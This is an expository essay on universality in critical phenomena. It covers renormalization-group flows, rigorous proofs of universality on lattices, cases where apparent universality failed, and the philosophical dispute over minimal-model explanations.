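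A fair coin that scores +1 or −1 has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of −2. If we subtract 3.5 from each throw of a die and divide the result by 1.708, the die has the same mean and variance, and its fourth cumulant is −1.27. Both distributions are symmetrical, so their third cumulants are zero. To include a nonzero third cumulant, the table also has a loaded coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, adjusted to the same mean and variance.

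| Doublings | Copies combined | Fair coin, fourth cumulant | Die, fourth cumulant | Loaded coin, third cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −1.27 | −2.67 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.63 | −1.89 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.32 | −1.33 |
| 5 | 32 | −0.063 | −0.040 | −0.47 |
| 10 | 1,024 | −0.0020 | −0.0012 | −0.083 |

After ten doublings, the distributions for the fair coin and the die are almost the same. The loaded coin's distribution approaches the same Gaussian more slowly, because lopsidedness takes longer to fade.

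Subtracting the mean matters much more. If the fair coin had scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, its mean of 0.5 would have grown to 16 after ten doublings, while its standard deviation stayed at 0.5. Subtracting the mean corresponds to setting a magnet to its critical temperature.

A Cauchy variable behaves differently. Its probability density, 1/[π(1 + x²)], is a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. About 6 per cent of draws fall more than 10 units from the centre, which practically never happens with a Gaussian of standard deviation 1. The variance is infinite, so the cumulant rule does not apply. Adding two independent Cauchy variables gives a Cauchy variable twice as wide, and dividing by √2 leaves it 1.414 times as wide as the originals. After ten steps it is 32 times as wide and no closer to a Gaussian.

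Dividing by 2 instead of √2 would leave the Cauchy distribution unchanged. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010) show in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* that changing the scaling in this way gives a family of fixed points called the Lévy stable laws. All of them except the Gaussian have infinite variance. The weight of the tails is a relevant detail because it determines which fixed point, if any, the sums approach.

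Over a limited range, it can be hard to tell which fixed point a quantity will approach. Suppose we discard every Cauchy draw beyond ±1,000. The variance is now finite, so the sums must eventually become Gaussian. But when the variance is rescaled to 1, the fourth cumulant starts at about 520 and is still 0.5 after ten doublings, as far from zero as the fair coin's was after two. Someone who saw only the first few doublings would think the flow was following the Cauchy pattern.

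The theorem also requires the quantities to be independent, or nearly so. Spins at a critical point are strongly dependent, and *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) explains that they need a different way of grouping and a different limit theorem. In the three-dimensional Ising model, eight cubic blocks make one block twice as wide. If the blocks were independent, the typical size of the total magnetization would grow by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. At the critical point, the measured and computed value of η implies a factor of about 5.6. Dividing by that factor gives a distribution whose shape is stable but not Gaussian.

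### A worked example with interacting spins

An exact step on the square lattice produces infinitely many couplings, so a calculation by hand needs an approximation. Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff devised one that keeps only one coupling, K, which is the strength of the interaction between neighbouring spins divided by the temperature, so it is large when the magnet is cold.

The step keeps every second spin in each direction, which doubles the lattice spacing. First we remove the bonds that do not lead to a retained spin and double the strength of the others to make up for the loss. Two neighbouring retained spins, σ₁ and σ₂, now interact only through one spin s between them, along two bonds of strength 2K. Summing over s = +1 and s = −1 gives

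e^(2K(σ₁+σ₂)) + e^(−2K(σ₁+σ₂)) = 2 cosh[2K(σ₁ + σ₂)].

This equals 2 cosh 4K if σ₁ and σ₂ agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ would give agreement a weight e^(2K′) times that of disagreement. The two match if e^(2K′) = cosh 4K, or

K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K.

When K is small, K′ is about 4K², which is smaller still, and the flow leads to zero coupling and complete disorder. When K is large, K′ is nearly 2K, and the flow leads to complete order. A fixed point at K* ≈ 0.305 separates the two cases. If K starts at 0.30, the first three steps give 0.297, 0.292 and 0.283, and the tenth gives 0.005. If K starts at 0.31, the first three steps give 0.314, 0.320 and 0.330, and the tenth gives 1.94. A starting value of 0.30 therefore describes a magnet with no magnetization, while 0.31, only 3 per cent higher, describes a magnetized one.

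The example also helps with a puzzle Wilson raised. Statistical mechanics calculates a magnet's properties by adding terms that vary smoothly with temperature, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth. Yet the magnetization vanishes abruptly at Tc. The function ½ ln cosh 4K is smooth everywhere, and so is the result of applying it any finite number of times. The sharp change appears only after infinitely many repetitions, which require an infinitely large magnet.

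The slope of the function at the fixed point, 2 tanh 4K* ≈ 1.679, determines the exponent. It gives y = ln 1.679 / ln 2 ≈ 0.747 and ν ≈ 1.34. Onsager's exact solution gives ν = 1 and a critical coupling of 0.441.

The approximation correctly finds two stable phases with an unstable point between them, and correctly predicts that a one-dimensional chain has no transition above absolute zero. But it misses the couplings across diagonals and among groups of four, and moving the bonds changes the routes by which spins influence one another. The error is larger in three dimensions, where the method gives ν ≈ 1.07 instead of 0.63. Because the calculation has only one coupling, it has no irrelevant parameters that could fade. It therefore illustrates how a fixed point determines an exponent, but cannot show that different materials reach the same fixed point.

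Another approximation, by Niemeijer and van Leeuwen, groups the spins of a triangular lattice in threes and gives each group the direction of most of its spins. It yields ν ≈ 1.13. A more elaborate version gives y = 1.053, very near the exact value of 1, but the same lecture notes describe this closeness as probably accidental. Universality allows the critical coupling to differ between lattices, and its true value is 0.275 on the triangular lattice and 0.441 on the square one. The true ν is 1 on both, so the difference between 1.34 and 1.13 comes entirely from the approximations.

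The formula for K′ is exact on an artificial lattice that we build by repeatedly replacing each bond with two double bonds joined end to end, so 1.34 is the correct value for that lattice. Its spins have the same two values and the same up-down symmetry as those on the square lattice, so the pattern of connections alone can put a system in a different universality class.

Computers can keep much more detail at each step. Ueda (2024), in *Renormalization group flow and fixed-point in tensor network representations*, represents the lattice as a network of numerical arrays and limits their size after each step. In one run at the critical temperature of the two-dimensional Ising model, this limit had little effect on lattices less than 256 sites wide. On larger lattices, the error grew as if the temperature were slightly different, and later as if a weak field were also present. The discarded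 details were small, but discarding them introduced an error with a relevant part.

### What determines the class

The number of dimensions matters because it affects which parameters are relevant. Wilson rewrote Landau's free energy in units that grow with the scale L, which multiplies the coefficient U by L^(4−d) in d dimensions. In five dimensions, each doubling of scale halves U, so the fluctuations that Landau ignored lose their influence and the mean-field exponents are correct. In three dimensions, U grows at first, then settles at a non-zero value, which gives a different fixed point. Wilson's simplified calculation is exact only for dimensions very close to four, but in three it gives ν = 0.6, much closer to the true 0.63 than the mean-field 0.5. In four dimensions, U is marginal, and the mean-field laws need logarithmic corrections.

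Coarse-graining also preserves symmetry. If the original magnet is symmetric between up and down, summing over some of its spins can't break that symmetry. Similarly, if the moments can point in any direction, they still can after every step, and the magnet cannot flow to the Ising fixed point. A slight bias toward one axis is relevant, however, so it grows with each step and eventually moves the magnet from iron's class to water's. Measurements too far from the critical temperature would then give the exponents of the wrong class.

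The asymmetry between high and low density in fluids does not put them in a separate universality class. Part of the asymmetry only changes which combinations of temperature and pressure act as the two relevant parameters, and the rest is irrelevant in the renormalization-group sense.

The range of the forces is the third main factor. In d dimensions, forces count as short-range if their energy falls faster than about 1/r^(d+2), where r is the distance. In three dimensions, this includes the attraction between neutral molecules, which falls as 1/r⁶, but not the magnetic force between two moments, whose energy falls only as 1/r³. In iron the magnetic force is relevant, but the new fixed point has exponents so close to the old ones that experiments can hardly distinguish them. The effect is larger in a uniaxial ferromagnet, where theory predicts mean-field exponents with logarithmic corrections.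 Experiments confirmed this in 1975. Water therefore matches uniaxial magnets only if the magnetic forces are weak or cancel, as they largely do when neighbouring moments point in opposite directions.

This list of factors applies to systems in thermal equilibrium, and other systems may require additional factors. *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (Fruchart and Vitelli, 2026) reviews efforts to extend universality classes to systems where A affects B differently from how B affects A, including predators and prey, and networks of neurons. Such systems usually need a constant supply of energy, and physicists are still working out which of their properties determine their universality class.

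### How fast irrelevant detail fades

In the three-dimensional Ising class, the irrelevant parameter that shrinks most slowly has y ≈ −0.83. Each doubling of scale multiplies it by 0.56, so ten doublings leave about 0.3 per cent. Detail fades faster in the two-dimensional model, where Ueda found corrections that fell as L^(−2) and smaller ones that fell as L^(−4). Doubling L therefore leaves a quarter of the first and a sixteenth of the second.

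The fading stops once the scale reaches the correlation length, because larger regions are no longer correlated. If the correlation length is one molecular spacing multiplied by |t|^(−0.63), then at 1 per cent from the critical temperature (|t| = 0.01) it is about 18 spacings. This allows only four doublings of the scale and leaves a tenth of the original detail. Reducing the detail to a hundredth requires |t| to be about 0.00015, close to where gravity begins to distort measurements on xenon. Experimenters on the ground therefore have only a narrow temperature range in which both the remaining detail and the effect of gravity are small.

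"Irrelevant" is a technical term, and an irrelevant parameter can still have large effects. For example, changing the shape of the lattice can change the critical coupling from 0.441 to 0.275. In five dimensions U is irrelevant, but we cannot set it to zero, because the magnetization would then be infinite by Landau's formula, M² = −R/(2U).

### What the method presupposes

The method needs a single space that contains descriptions of all the systems being compared. Physicists can put water and a magnet in the same space by dividing the fluid into cells about the size of a molecule and writing +1 for a full cell and −1 for an empty one. Attraction between molecules then favours neighbouring full cells, much as the interaction in a magnet favours aligned spins. A comparison between an animal and a trained neural network would need a similar translation. Recording both neurons and artificial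 units as lists of numbers is not enough to make a shared flow meaningful, because share prices are also lists of numbers.

Renormalization also requires a scale along which to coarse-grain. In a magnet, distance determines which spins to group first. Coin tosses are interchangeable, so they can be paired in any way. In a fully connected neural network, each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, so the connections don't determine which units are neighbours. A researcher can group units by how strongly their activity is correlated, but would then have to show that the results don't depend on that choice.

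Locality keeps the endless list of couplings manageable because the couplings each step creates weaken quickly with distance. Fruchart and Vitelli note that physical space constrains interactions in this way and also helps to select which quantities are natural to measure. If every spin interacts equally with every other, the mean-field exponents become exact. Shared mean-field exponents are therefore weak evidence of a deeper similarity, since two densely connected systems could both have an exponent of 1/2 merely because neither has any geometry.

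Finally, something has to tune the system to its critical point. Batterman points out that only an infinite system exactly at criticality flows all the way to the fixed point. A real sample starts nearby, approaches the fixed point for a while and then moves away as the relevant parameters grow. In a centimetre of water, the length scale can double about 25 times between the size of a molecule and the size of the container, but the water stays near the fixed point through all of these doublings only if its temperature and pressure are extremely close to their critical values.

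Without tuning, systems flow to the trivial fixed points instead. Hot magnets of every kind end up at complete disorder, where there are no critical exponents to compare. They look alike on large scales because distant parts are almost independent and the central limit theorem applies. A resemblance between brains and neural networks could have an equally ordinary cause, unless evolution, learning or training had brought both close to a critical point.

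## Mathematical proofs of universality and systems where it fails

The renormalization group explains why different systems share critical exponents, but for most models this explanation is not a proof. Practical calculations discard couplings at every step, usually without bounding the resulting error. A proof must show that a fixed point exists in the infinite-dimensional space of descriptions, and that two different lattices, each tuned to its critical point, both flow to it. The linear rule that yields the exponents holds only near the fixed point, and real lattices start far from it.

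Aernout van Enter, Roberto Fernández and Alan Sokal showed in 1993 that even a single renormalization step can fail, because for some common ways of forming blocks at low temperature, no well-behaved set of couplings reproduces the statistics of the block spins. Hutchcroft (2025), in *Dimension dependence of critical phenomena in long-range percolation*, describes universality as still mostly conjectural, even for idealized two-dimensional models.

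Mathematicians usually work with scaling limits instead. They keep a region fixed, shrink the lattice spacing inside it toward zero, and ask whether the random pattern in the region converges to a limit. Two lattices behave alike on large scales if their limits are the same. Random walks are the best-understood case. Any walk with independent steps, zero mean and finite variance converges to Brownian motion, which looks the same in every direction even if the walker can move only along a grid. There are also proofs for interacting models in high dimensions, such as percolation in more than ten, where the interaction stops affecting large-scale behavior and the exponents take their mean-field values. Proofs for interacting models are much harder in two and three dimensions.

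### Smirnov's theorem

Percolation models liquid seeping through porous rock. Each site of a lattice, or each bond between neighbouring sites, is open with probability p, independently of the others. Connected open sites or bonds form clusters, and above a critical probability one cluster is infinite. The order parameter is the chance that a given site belongs to the infinite cluster. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude produced a computer-checked proof that this chance is zero at the critical probability in every dimension from two upward, so the transition is continuous. *Notes on Kozma and Nitzan's proof of θ(p_c)=0* (2026) cites the proof.

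In 2001 Stanislav Smirnov proved that site percolation on the triangular lattice, whose critical probability is 1/2, has a conformally invariant scaling limit. The theorem gives exact probabilities for the existence of open paths between parts of a boundary. In an equilateral triangle, for example, consider a segment that starts at one corner and covers a fraction x of an adjacent side. As the lattice becomes finer, the probability that an open path joins this segment to the side opposite the corner tends to x. A conformal map extends this result to any other shape without holes. Smirnov and Wendelin Werner used the theorem to derive critical exponents, including β = 5/36 and ν = 4/3.

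The proof depends on an identity particular to that model. In Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Prove Symmetry of Phase Transitions*, Smirnov calls it "magic" and says he could not find it elsewhere. Physicists expected bond percolation on the square lattice to have the same exponents, but the proof did not extend to it. Twenty-five years later, *Conformal invariance of the six-vertex model's height function* (Averous, Duminil-Copin and colleagues, 2026) still lists only a handful of models with proofs of conformal invariance, including the two-dimensional Ising model.

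### Turning one lattice into another

Hansen and Manolescu (2026), in *Universality of Large-Scale Geometry For Critical Random-Cluster Models*, compare lattices with each other directly, without first finding the limit. In the random-cluster model each bond is open or closed, and the probability of a configuration is proportional to

q^(number of clusters) × (a factor p for each open bond) × (a factor 1 − p for each closed bond),

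where p can differ from bond to bond. With q = 1 this is ordinary bond percolation. The case q = 2 corresponds to the Ising model, and q = 3 and q = 4 correspond to Potts models, whose spins take three or four values.

The theorem covers every q from 1 to 4 and every lattice that is isoradial and periodic in two directions. "Isoradial" means that the corners of each face lie on a circle of radius 1 whose centre is inside the face. The square, triangular and hexagonal lattices qualify, as do many less regular ones. The local geometry determines each bond's probability, and these probabilities make the model critical.

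Hansen and Manolescu draw loops around the clusters and shrink the lattice by a factor δ, so that the circles have radius δ. They compare these loops with those on a square lattice shrunk by the same factor. They prove that the two random patterns can be generated together so that, except with a probability of about δ^c, every loop in either pattern within a distance 1/δ^c of the origin has a partner in the other that stays within about δ^c of it. The constant c is positive and can depend on the lattice, but the theorem doesn't give its value. If c were 0.1, a δ of one millionth would guarantee agreement only to within about 0.25, so the theorem establishes that the differences vanish as δ approaches zero, but not that they vanish quickly.

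The proof uses the star-triangle transformation, which replaces a triangle of three bonds with a star of three bonds that join the same corners to a new site in the middle, or the reverse. In ordinary percolation, if each bond of the triangle is open with probability 0.3473 and each bond of the star with probability 0.6527, the connections between the three corners have the same probabilities in both.

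| Connections among the corners | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| One particular pair only | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| All three | 0.278 | 0.278 |

There are three possible pairs of corners, so the probabilities add up to 1. The rest of the lattice connects to the triangle only through its corners, so the replacement changes no connection elsewhere. Replacing every upward-pointing triangle of a triangular lattice with a star produces a hexagonal lattice. The critical probability is 0.3473 for the triangular lattice and 0.6527 for the hexagonal one.

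Reaching the square lattice takes many more moves. Each bond is the diagonal of a rhombus with sides of length 1, and these rhombi tile the plane. A star or a triangle occupies three rhombi that form a hexagon, and the move rotates this hexagon by 180 degrees. Repeated moves slide one row of rhombi past another. Hansen and Manolescu first gather the rhombi into large blocks, then flip the blocks until they have a square lattice. Each move can slightly shift the loops near it, and finer lattices need more moves, so the hard part is bounding the total shift. The estimates build on *Rotational invariance in critical planar lattice models* (2020), in which Duminil-Copin, Kozlowski and colleagues proved that the critical model on the square lattice looks the same in every direction at large scales.

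The comparison extends this symmetry to the whole family. A periodic isoradial lattice remains periodic and isoradial when we rotate it by any angle. The original and the rotated copy are both close to the same square lattice, so they are close to each other.

The theorem doesn't cover bonds between distant sites, or site percolation on the triangular lattice, which is Smirnov's model. It therefore doesn't connect that model with bond percolation on any lattice.

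### The limits still in question

The comparison is most powerful when the limit is known on one lattice. In *Conformal invariance of the planar four-state Potts model and its random-cluster representation*, Averous, Duminil-Copin and colleagues (2026) found the limit for q = 4 on the square lattice, where the loops converge to a known random family called CLE(4). By Hansen and Manolescu's theorem, the loops on the triangular and hexagonal lattices have the same limit in the full plane. For q = 2, earlier work had found the limit directly. On 3 November 2026, Hansen and Manolescu still described the limit as conjectural for all other values of q between 1 and 4, including the case of ordinary bond percolation.

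An OpenAI preprint, *Conformal limits of critical square-lattice random-cluster interfaces*, would fill at least part of this gap if its proof is correct. It is one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them for errors. This one was apparently not among them, because Qiu (2026), in *Universal rotational invariance of two-point functions in cubic lattice models*, still cited it on 26 November as an announced result that no referee had reviewed. No independent or computer check of the proof is known.

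If the proof is correct, bond percolation on the square lattice has a conformally invariant limit, presumably the same one as Smirnov's model. Hansen and Manolescu's theorem would then extend the limit to bond percolation on the triangular and hexagonal lattices. That would prove universality across several lattices and two rules for opening them.

### A symmetry in three dimensions

The star-triangle method relies on structure special to two dimensions, but the best-measured fluids and magnets are three-dimensional. Qiu's own theorem concerns the two-point function g(x), which measures how strongly the spin at the origin is correlated with the spin at x. A cubic lattice has only 48 rotations and reflections, so correlations could decay differently along an axis and along a diagonal, even at large distances. Qiu proves that at large distances g has nearly the same value at any two points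 equally far from the origin, relative to the typical size of correlations at that distance. The theorem holds at the critical point for the Ising model, Potts models, and magnets with two- or three-component spins.

The proof starts from a property called reflection positivity. If a quantity depends only on the spins on one side of a mirror plane through the lattice, the average of its product with the same quantity for the mirror-image spins is never negative. Correlations between planes parallel to the mirror are therefore sums of decaying exponentials with positive weights. A cubic lattice has suitable mirrors parallel to its faces and along its diagonals, and the same function g has to satisfy the conditions from both kinds of mirror.

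Qiu combines the conditions by letting the angle θ take complex values. The conditions limit the growth of the angular dependence to e^(2|Im θ|), where Im θ is the imaginary part of the angle. Cubic symmetry allows only variations that repeat at least four times in a full turn. Those would grow at least as fast as e^(4|Im θ|), so none can be present, and the large-scale correlations don't depend on direction. Qiu verified the main results with the proof assistant Lean.

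The theorem doesn't determine how correlations fall with distance, so it gives no value for η and doesn't establish scale invariance. It also applies to the Ising model and to magnets with two or three spin components, which belong to different universality classes, so rotational symmetry can't identify a class. But the conformal bootstrap assumes this symmetry, and the theorem proves it for two-point functions.

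### Exponents that vary continuously

In 1971 Rodney Baxter solved a two-dimensional model whose exponents depend on the strength of a microscopic interaction. In the eight-vertex model, every bond of a square lattice carries an arrow, and an even number of arrows must point into each site, which leaves eight possible arrangements. An equivalent description has two Ising models on interlocking lattices, with an interaction that couples pairs of spins in one to pairs in the other. Baxter's solution gives

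ν = π/(2μ), β = π/(16μ) and α = 2 − π/μ,

where μ lies between 0 and π and depends on that interaction. Without the interaction, μ = π/2 and the exponents have their Ising values of ν = 1, β = 1/8 and α = 0. At μ = 2π/3, ν is 0.75 and β is about 0.094.

The renormalization group can explain this. The interaction between the two Ising models is exactly marginal, like the variance of the coin tosses, so each interaction strength has its own fixed point, and these points form a continuous line. The dimension, the range of the forces, the exponent η (1/4) and the ratio β/ν (1/8) are the same all along the line. An experimenter who measured only η would wrongly put all these systems in the Ising class.

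Averous and colleagues have proved similar behaviour in a related model, the six-vertex model. In this model, exactly two arrows point into each site, and the arrows describe the slopes of a surface whose heights are whole numbers. Two of the six possible arrangements of arrows at a site have weight w, and the other four have weight 1. They show that, over a range of w, the surface converges to a Gaussian free field, a standard random surface, with variance 2/arccos(1 − w²/2). The variance is 0.95 at w = 1.74 and 0.80 at w = 1.90. Some correlations in the limiting field follow power laws that depend on this variance, so w affects large-scale quantities even though the limit is a Gaussian free field throughout this range.

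### Range and geometry

Long-range interactions can also make exponents vary. If the interaction energy in d dimensions falls with distance r as 1/r^(d+σ), and σ is small enough for the long-range part to dominate, theory predicts that correlations at the critical point fall as 1/r^(d−σ). In two dimensions, changing σ from 1 to 1.2 changes the correlations from 1/r to 1/r^0.8. Two such systems can therefore have the same dimension and symmetry but belong to different universality classes.

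Hutchcroft counts at least eight qualitatively different kinds of critical behaviour for each model of this type, depending on the dimension and the range. Long-range percolation is also one of the areas where proofs have advanced furthest, since mathematicians have verified almost all of the heuristic theory in the regime where long connections dominate. In one dimension, if the chance of a connection falls as the inverse square of distance, the transition is discontinuous because the density of the infinite cluster jumps at the critical point, according to a theorem cited in *No infinite cluster at criticality for long-range percolation with fast-decaying interactions* (2026).

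We build a hierarchical lattice by repeatedly replacing each bond with the same small graph. The artificial lattice on which Migdal and Kadanoff's formula is exact is one example. On hierarchical lattices, the pattern of connections matters in ways that no list of dimensions captures. For percolation, one renormalization step converts p, the probability that a bond is open, into φ(p), the probability that the small graph connects its two ends.

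*Iterated Graph Systems (II)* (Neroli, 2026) compares two graphs with six bonds each. "Tie" consists of two triangles joined at a corner, with φ(p) = (p + p² − p³)². "Gem" joins its ends by one route of two bonds and another of four, with φ(p) = p² + p⁴ − p⁶. Their critical probabilities differ, at 0.671 and 0.819, but φ has the same slope, 1.624, at both critical points. Since each step doubles the length, ν = ln 2 / ln 1.624 ≈ 1.43 for both graphs. The other exponents that Neroli uses to define a universality class also agree. Both graphs combine the same two operations, putting two bonds end to end and putting a single bond alongside a pair, but in opposite orders. After many repetitions, the two sequences differ only in where they start, which is why the exponents match.

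Longer sequences of operations can be rearranged in ways that do change the exponents. The dimensions Neroli considers, which include the ordinary fractal dimension of the lattice, come from quantities that multiply when we combine operations, such as the number of bonds. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so these dimensions stay the same after the rearrangement. Neroli proves that no finite list of them determines the universality class. This confirms what Hauser and Saxena found in 1986, when they calculated different values of ν for hierarchical lattices with the same dimensions and connectivity.

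Three dimensions together determine Neroli's exponents, but two of them describe the critical cluster itself. One measures how the cluster's mass grows with its size, and the other measures growth in the number of bonds that the connection between its ends depends on. Finding these two dimensions requires already having solved much of the problem.

Neroli also constructs infinitely many lattices that have the same exponents but no common scale factor, however many steps we group together. One lattice might grow by powers of one number and another by powers of a second number, where no power of the first equals a power of the second. Neroli places these lattices in one class because that paper defines a class by its exponents. If a class requires a shared fixed point, equal exponents are not enough to place them in the same class.

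### A spin chain that matched at first

The Heisenberg spin chain is a row of quantum spins in which neighbours interact equally in all directions. Simulations at very high temperature showed that its magnetization spreads over a distance proportional to t^(2/3), where t is time, faster than the t^(1/2) of ordinary diffusion. The exponent 2/3 is characteristic of the KPZ class, named after Mehran Kardar, Giorgio Parisi and Yi-Cheng Zhang, whose 1986 equation describes growing surfaces. The shape of the correlations also matched the KPZ class, and physicists conjectured that the spin chain belonged to it.

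Rosenberg, Andersen and colleagues (*Dynamics of magnetization at infinite temperature in a Heisenberg spin chain*, 2024) tested the conjecture with 46 superconducting qubits on a Google quantum processor. They prepared random starting states, let the spins interact, and measured how much magnetization had crossed the middle of the chain. They repeated this many times to obtain the full probability distribution of that amount, whereas earlier work had relied mainly on averages.

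The mean and variance grew as expected for the KPZ class, but the third and fourth moments, which reflect the distribution's lopsidedness and the weight of its tails, did not fit. Symmetry explains part of the disagreement. If the two halves of the chain start with equal average magnetization, exchanging them reverses the direction of the transfer, so the distribution must be symmetrical. The corresponding KPZ distribution is lopsided, with a skewness of about 0.36, because a growing surface has a preferred direction. The experiment covered only short times, but the symmetry holds at all times, so a longer run could not remove the mismatch for balanced starting states.

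The exponent was a real regularity, and it still needed an explanation. The mistake was to infer the rest of the distribution from it.

### Five requirements for a shared class

These proofs and failures suggest a test for any claim that two systems belong to the same universality class.

1. The claim names an observable, together with the conditions and the range of scales for which it should agree. Eight-vertex models agree in η and disagree in ν, so "the same critical behaviour" is too vague to check.

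2. A common coarse-graining applies to both systems and puts the results in one space of descriptions, as the division of a fluid into full and empty cells does for water and a magnet.

3. There is a reason for convergence. The best is a theorem with a rate, like Hansen and Manolescu's δ^c, and a renormalization-group calculation is the usual substitute. Failing both, measurements at several scales should show the differences shrinking as the scale grows.

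4. The relevant parameters match. These include the distance from the critical point as well as whatever fixes the class, such as dimension, symmetry and the range of interactions. Marginal parameters need the same attention, since Baxter's model shows that one of them can change the exponents without ever growing. For dynamics, conserved quantities count too.

5. The claim makes a prediction that survives checks beyond the first match. It might concern a second exponent, a relation between exponents or a full distribution, and the researchers should state it before they measure it.

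For their static exponents, water and the uniaxial magnet do well on all five requirements, although calculation and simulation support the third but do not prove it. The spin chain had a precise observable and an impressive first match but failed the fifth requirement. If a brain and a trained network shared one exponent, that alone would satisfy only the first. The resemblance might be real, but it would not justify assigning a number measured in the brain to the network.

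## The philosophical dispute over what the explanation shows

Anyone who claims that two systems share a universality class needs to explain why they behave alike. Physicists use the renormalization group to explain this for water and a uniaxial magnet, but philosophers disagree about which part of the calculation provides the explanation. Some say it is the features the two systems share, such as the number of dimensions, while others say it is the demonstration that everything else makes no difference. The answer affects what someone would have to show before adding a new system to a class.

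### Batterman's argument

The philosopher Robert Batterman started the debate with an article in 2000 and a book in 2002. He separates two questions about any recurring pattern. The first is why a particular rainbow, for example, has its spacing and brightness, and the answer may mention the sizes and shapes of the drops in that shower. The second is why rainbows keep the same pattern when the drops differ from shower to shower. Batterman argues that answering the first question for every rainbow would still not answer the second.

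The same is true of critical exponents. Suppose a computer solved the quantum mechanics of every molecule in a sample of water and got β = 0.326, then did the same for a magnet and got the same value. Both derivations would be correct, but their agreement would still look like a coincidence. Batterman quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who thought such a computation would give no understanding of why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry.

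Franklin (2018) offers an analogy in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*. A traveller finds that in every house in a foreign country the youngest child sleeps with their head lower than their feet. One family says this will make the child taller, another that it sends blood to the brain, and a third that it keeps the head cool. The traveller still wants to know why the whole country does it. Franklin calls the house-by-house answer a "specific" explanation. A "common" explanation identifies something the cases share and shows that it is enough to produce the behaviour.

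This much of the argument is sound, and most of Batterman's critics accept it. They part company over his next step, which is that explaining universality means explaining stability under perturbation. He takes the idea from Kadanoff, who in 1971 imagined adding a parameter λ to the description of a magnet and changing it gradually from 0 to 1. It might be the strength of the interaction between next-nearest neighbours, as a fraction of the strength between nearest neighbours. If the magnetization at λ = 0 is m₀(h, t), where h is the applied field and t the distance from the critical temperature, then universality requires that at other values of λ

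m = a m₀(bh, ct).

The multipliers a, b and c depend on λ. With no applied field, m₀ varies as |t|^β, so m varies as a c^β |t|^β, and the exponent is unchanged. Other perturbations do change the exponent. If λ gradually frees the magnetic moments from a single axis, so that they can point in any direction, the magnet ends up in a different universality class. Batterman concludes that there are two things to explain: why the exponents stay the same under most changes in microscopic detail, and why they depend on dimension and symmetry.

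### Minimal models and the lattice gas

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, applied this idea to models. A minimal model is a highly simplified model that scientists use to explain real systems because it falls in the same universality class as those systems. Their main example is ordinary fluid flow, which involves no critical point. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of water, air and many other fluids without representing their molecules.

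The lattice gas automaton is a computer model in which particles move on a hexagonal grid. Each particle has one of six directions and moves one step that way at each time step. When particles collide with zero total momentum, their directions turn by 60 degrees. These rules look nothing like the forces between water molecules, yet the average over thousands of particles and steps closely resembles the motion of a real fluid. In a pipe, for example, the flow has the correct parabolic profile, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls.

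On a common-features account, a model explains its target by sharing the target's explanatory features. For the fluid model, these features would be locality (particles affect only their neighbours), conservation (of particle number and momentum) and symmetry (the fluid has no preferred direction). Batterman and Rice agree that the model and real fluids share these features, but deny that sharing them makes the model explanatory. They argue that a list of shared features doesn't explain why the behaviour requires them, why the other details are irrelevant, or why such different systems share them. In their view, the renormalization group explains all three.

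The symmetry in this example is a good reason to take the second question seriously. A hexagonal grid has preferred directions and water does not, so the model's rules lack the fluid's full symmetry. A calculation shows that six directions are nevertheless enough to make the averaged flow equations independent of the grid's orientation. An earlier lattice gas on a square grid, with four directions, also conserved particles and momentum, but its flow depended on the grid's orientation. Nobody could have told by looking at the two grids that only one would behave like water.

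### Lange's objections and McKenna's replies

Marc Lange raised three objections to Batterman and Rice's account in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015). McKenna defends the account against all three in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2021).

Lange first points out that class membership is symmetrical. If the lattice gas explains the behaviour of water because both belong to one class, then water should explain the behaviour of the lattice gas equally well, but scientists never explain a simple model by citing a messy real system. McKenna replies that Batterman and Rice wanted to explain a pattern across many fluids, and did not mean the model to explain water. Their explanation is the calculation that puts those fluids and the model in one class.

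This reply works, but it treats the minimal model as just a convenient member of the class. The symmetry is also harmless for prediction. Once we know that two systems belong to the same class, a measurement on either is evidence about the other, whichever we would cite in an explanation.

Lange's second objection is that the account becomes a common-features account, the kind it was meant to replace, because flowing to the same fixed point is itself a feature that all members of a class share. McKenna answers that Batterman and Rice were criticizing a narrower kind of account. In their sense, a common-features account gives a single answer to two questions, namely how accurate a model must be to explain and what makes it explanatory. Flowing to a particular fixed point might answer the second question, but a modeller cannot use it to decide which parts of a fluid to represent accurately.

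Lange has the stronger argument, because a shared fixed point is a shared feature on any ordinary reading. It is an unusual feature, though, because nobody can find it by examining water or the model separately. Finding it requires a calculation that separates the details that matter from those that don't, and Batterman and Rice wanted to emphasise this step.

The third objection is that an explanation need not answer their three questions. If a symmetry explains how a fluid flows, the explanation isn't incomplete merely because someone can ask where the symmetry came from. McKenna replies that we cannot use the lattice gas to explain anything until we have answered them. Without those answers, its agreement with water might be a coincidence, and engineers would not know how far to rely on it.

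Lange is right that an explanation can cite the features the systems share without accounting for why they share them. Physicists, for example, can explain the flow of water by the conservation of momentum without first explaining why momentum is conserved. But McKenna is also right that the explanation must show why the other details are irrelevant. Otherwise, there is no reason to expect the shared features to produce the same behaviour in both systems.

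### Shared features and what makes them sufficient

Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, objects on different grounds that the renormalization group does not answer the three questions, at least not alone. It shows that certain details are irrelevant, but not why. He draws a comparison with the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebral cortex yet seems irrelevant to consciousness. Knowing that it is irrelevant does not tell us why. Nor does the renormalization group explain why water has no preferred direction while some liquid crystals do. To explain this, physicists had to study the liquid crystals themselves, whose molecules are often rod-shaped.

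Povich also thinks the questions are unnecessary. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. Their shape explains their common behaviour even if we can't explain why colour makes no difference or why such different objects are all round. He adds that explanations would never end if each one had to explain the features it cites. Lange had made the same point independently.

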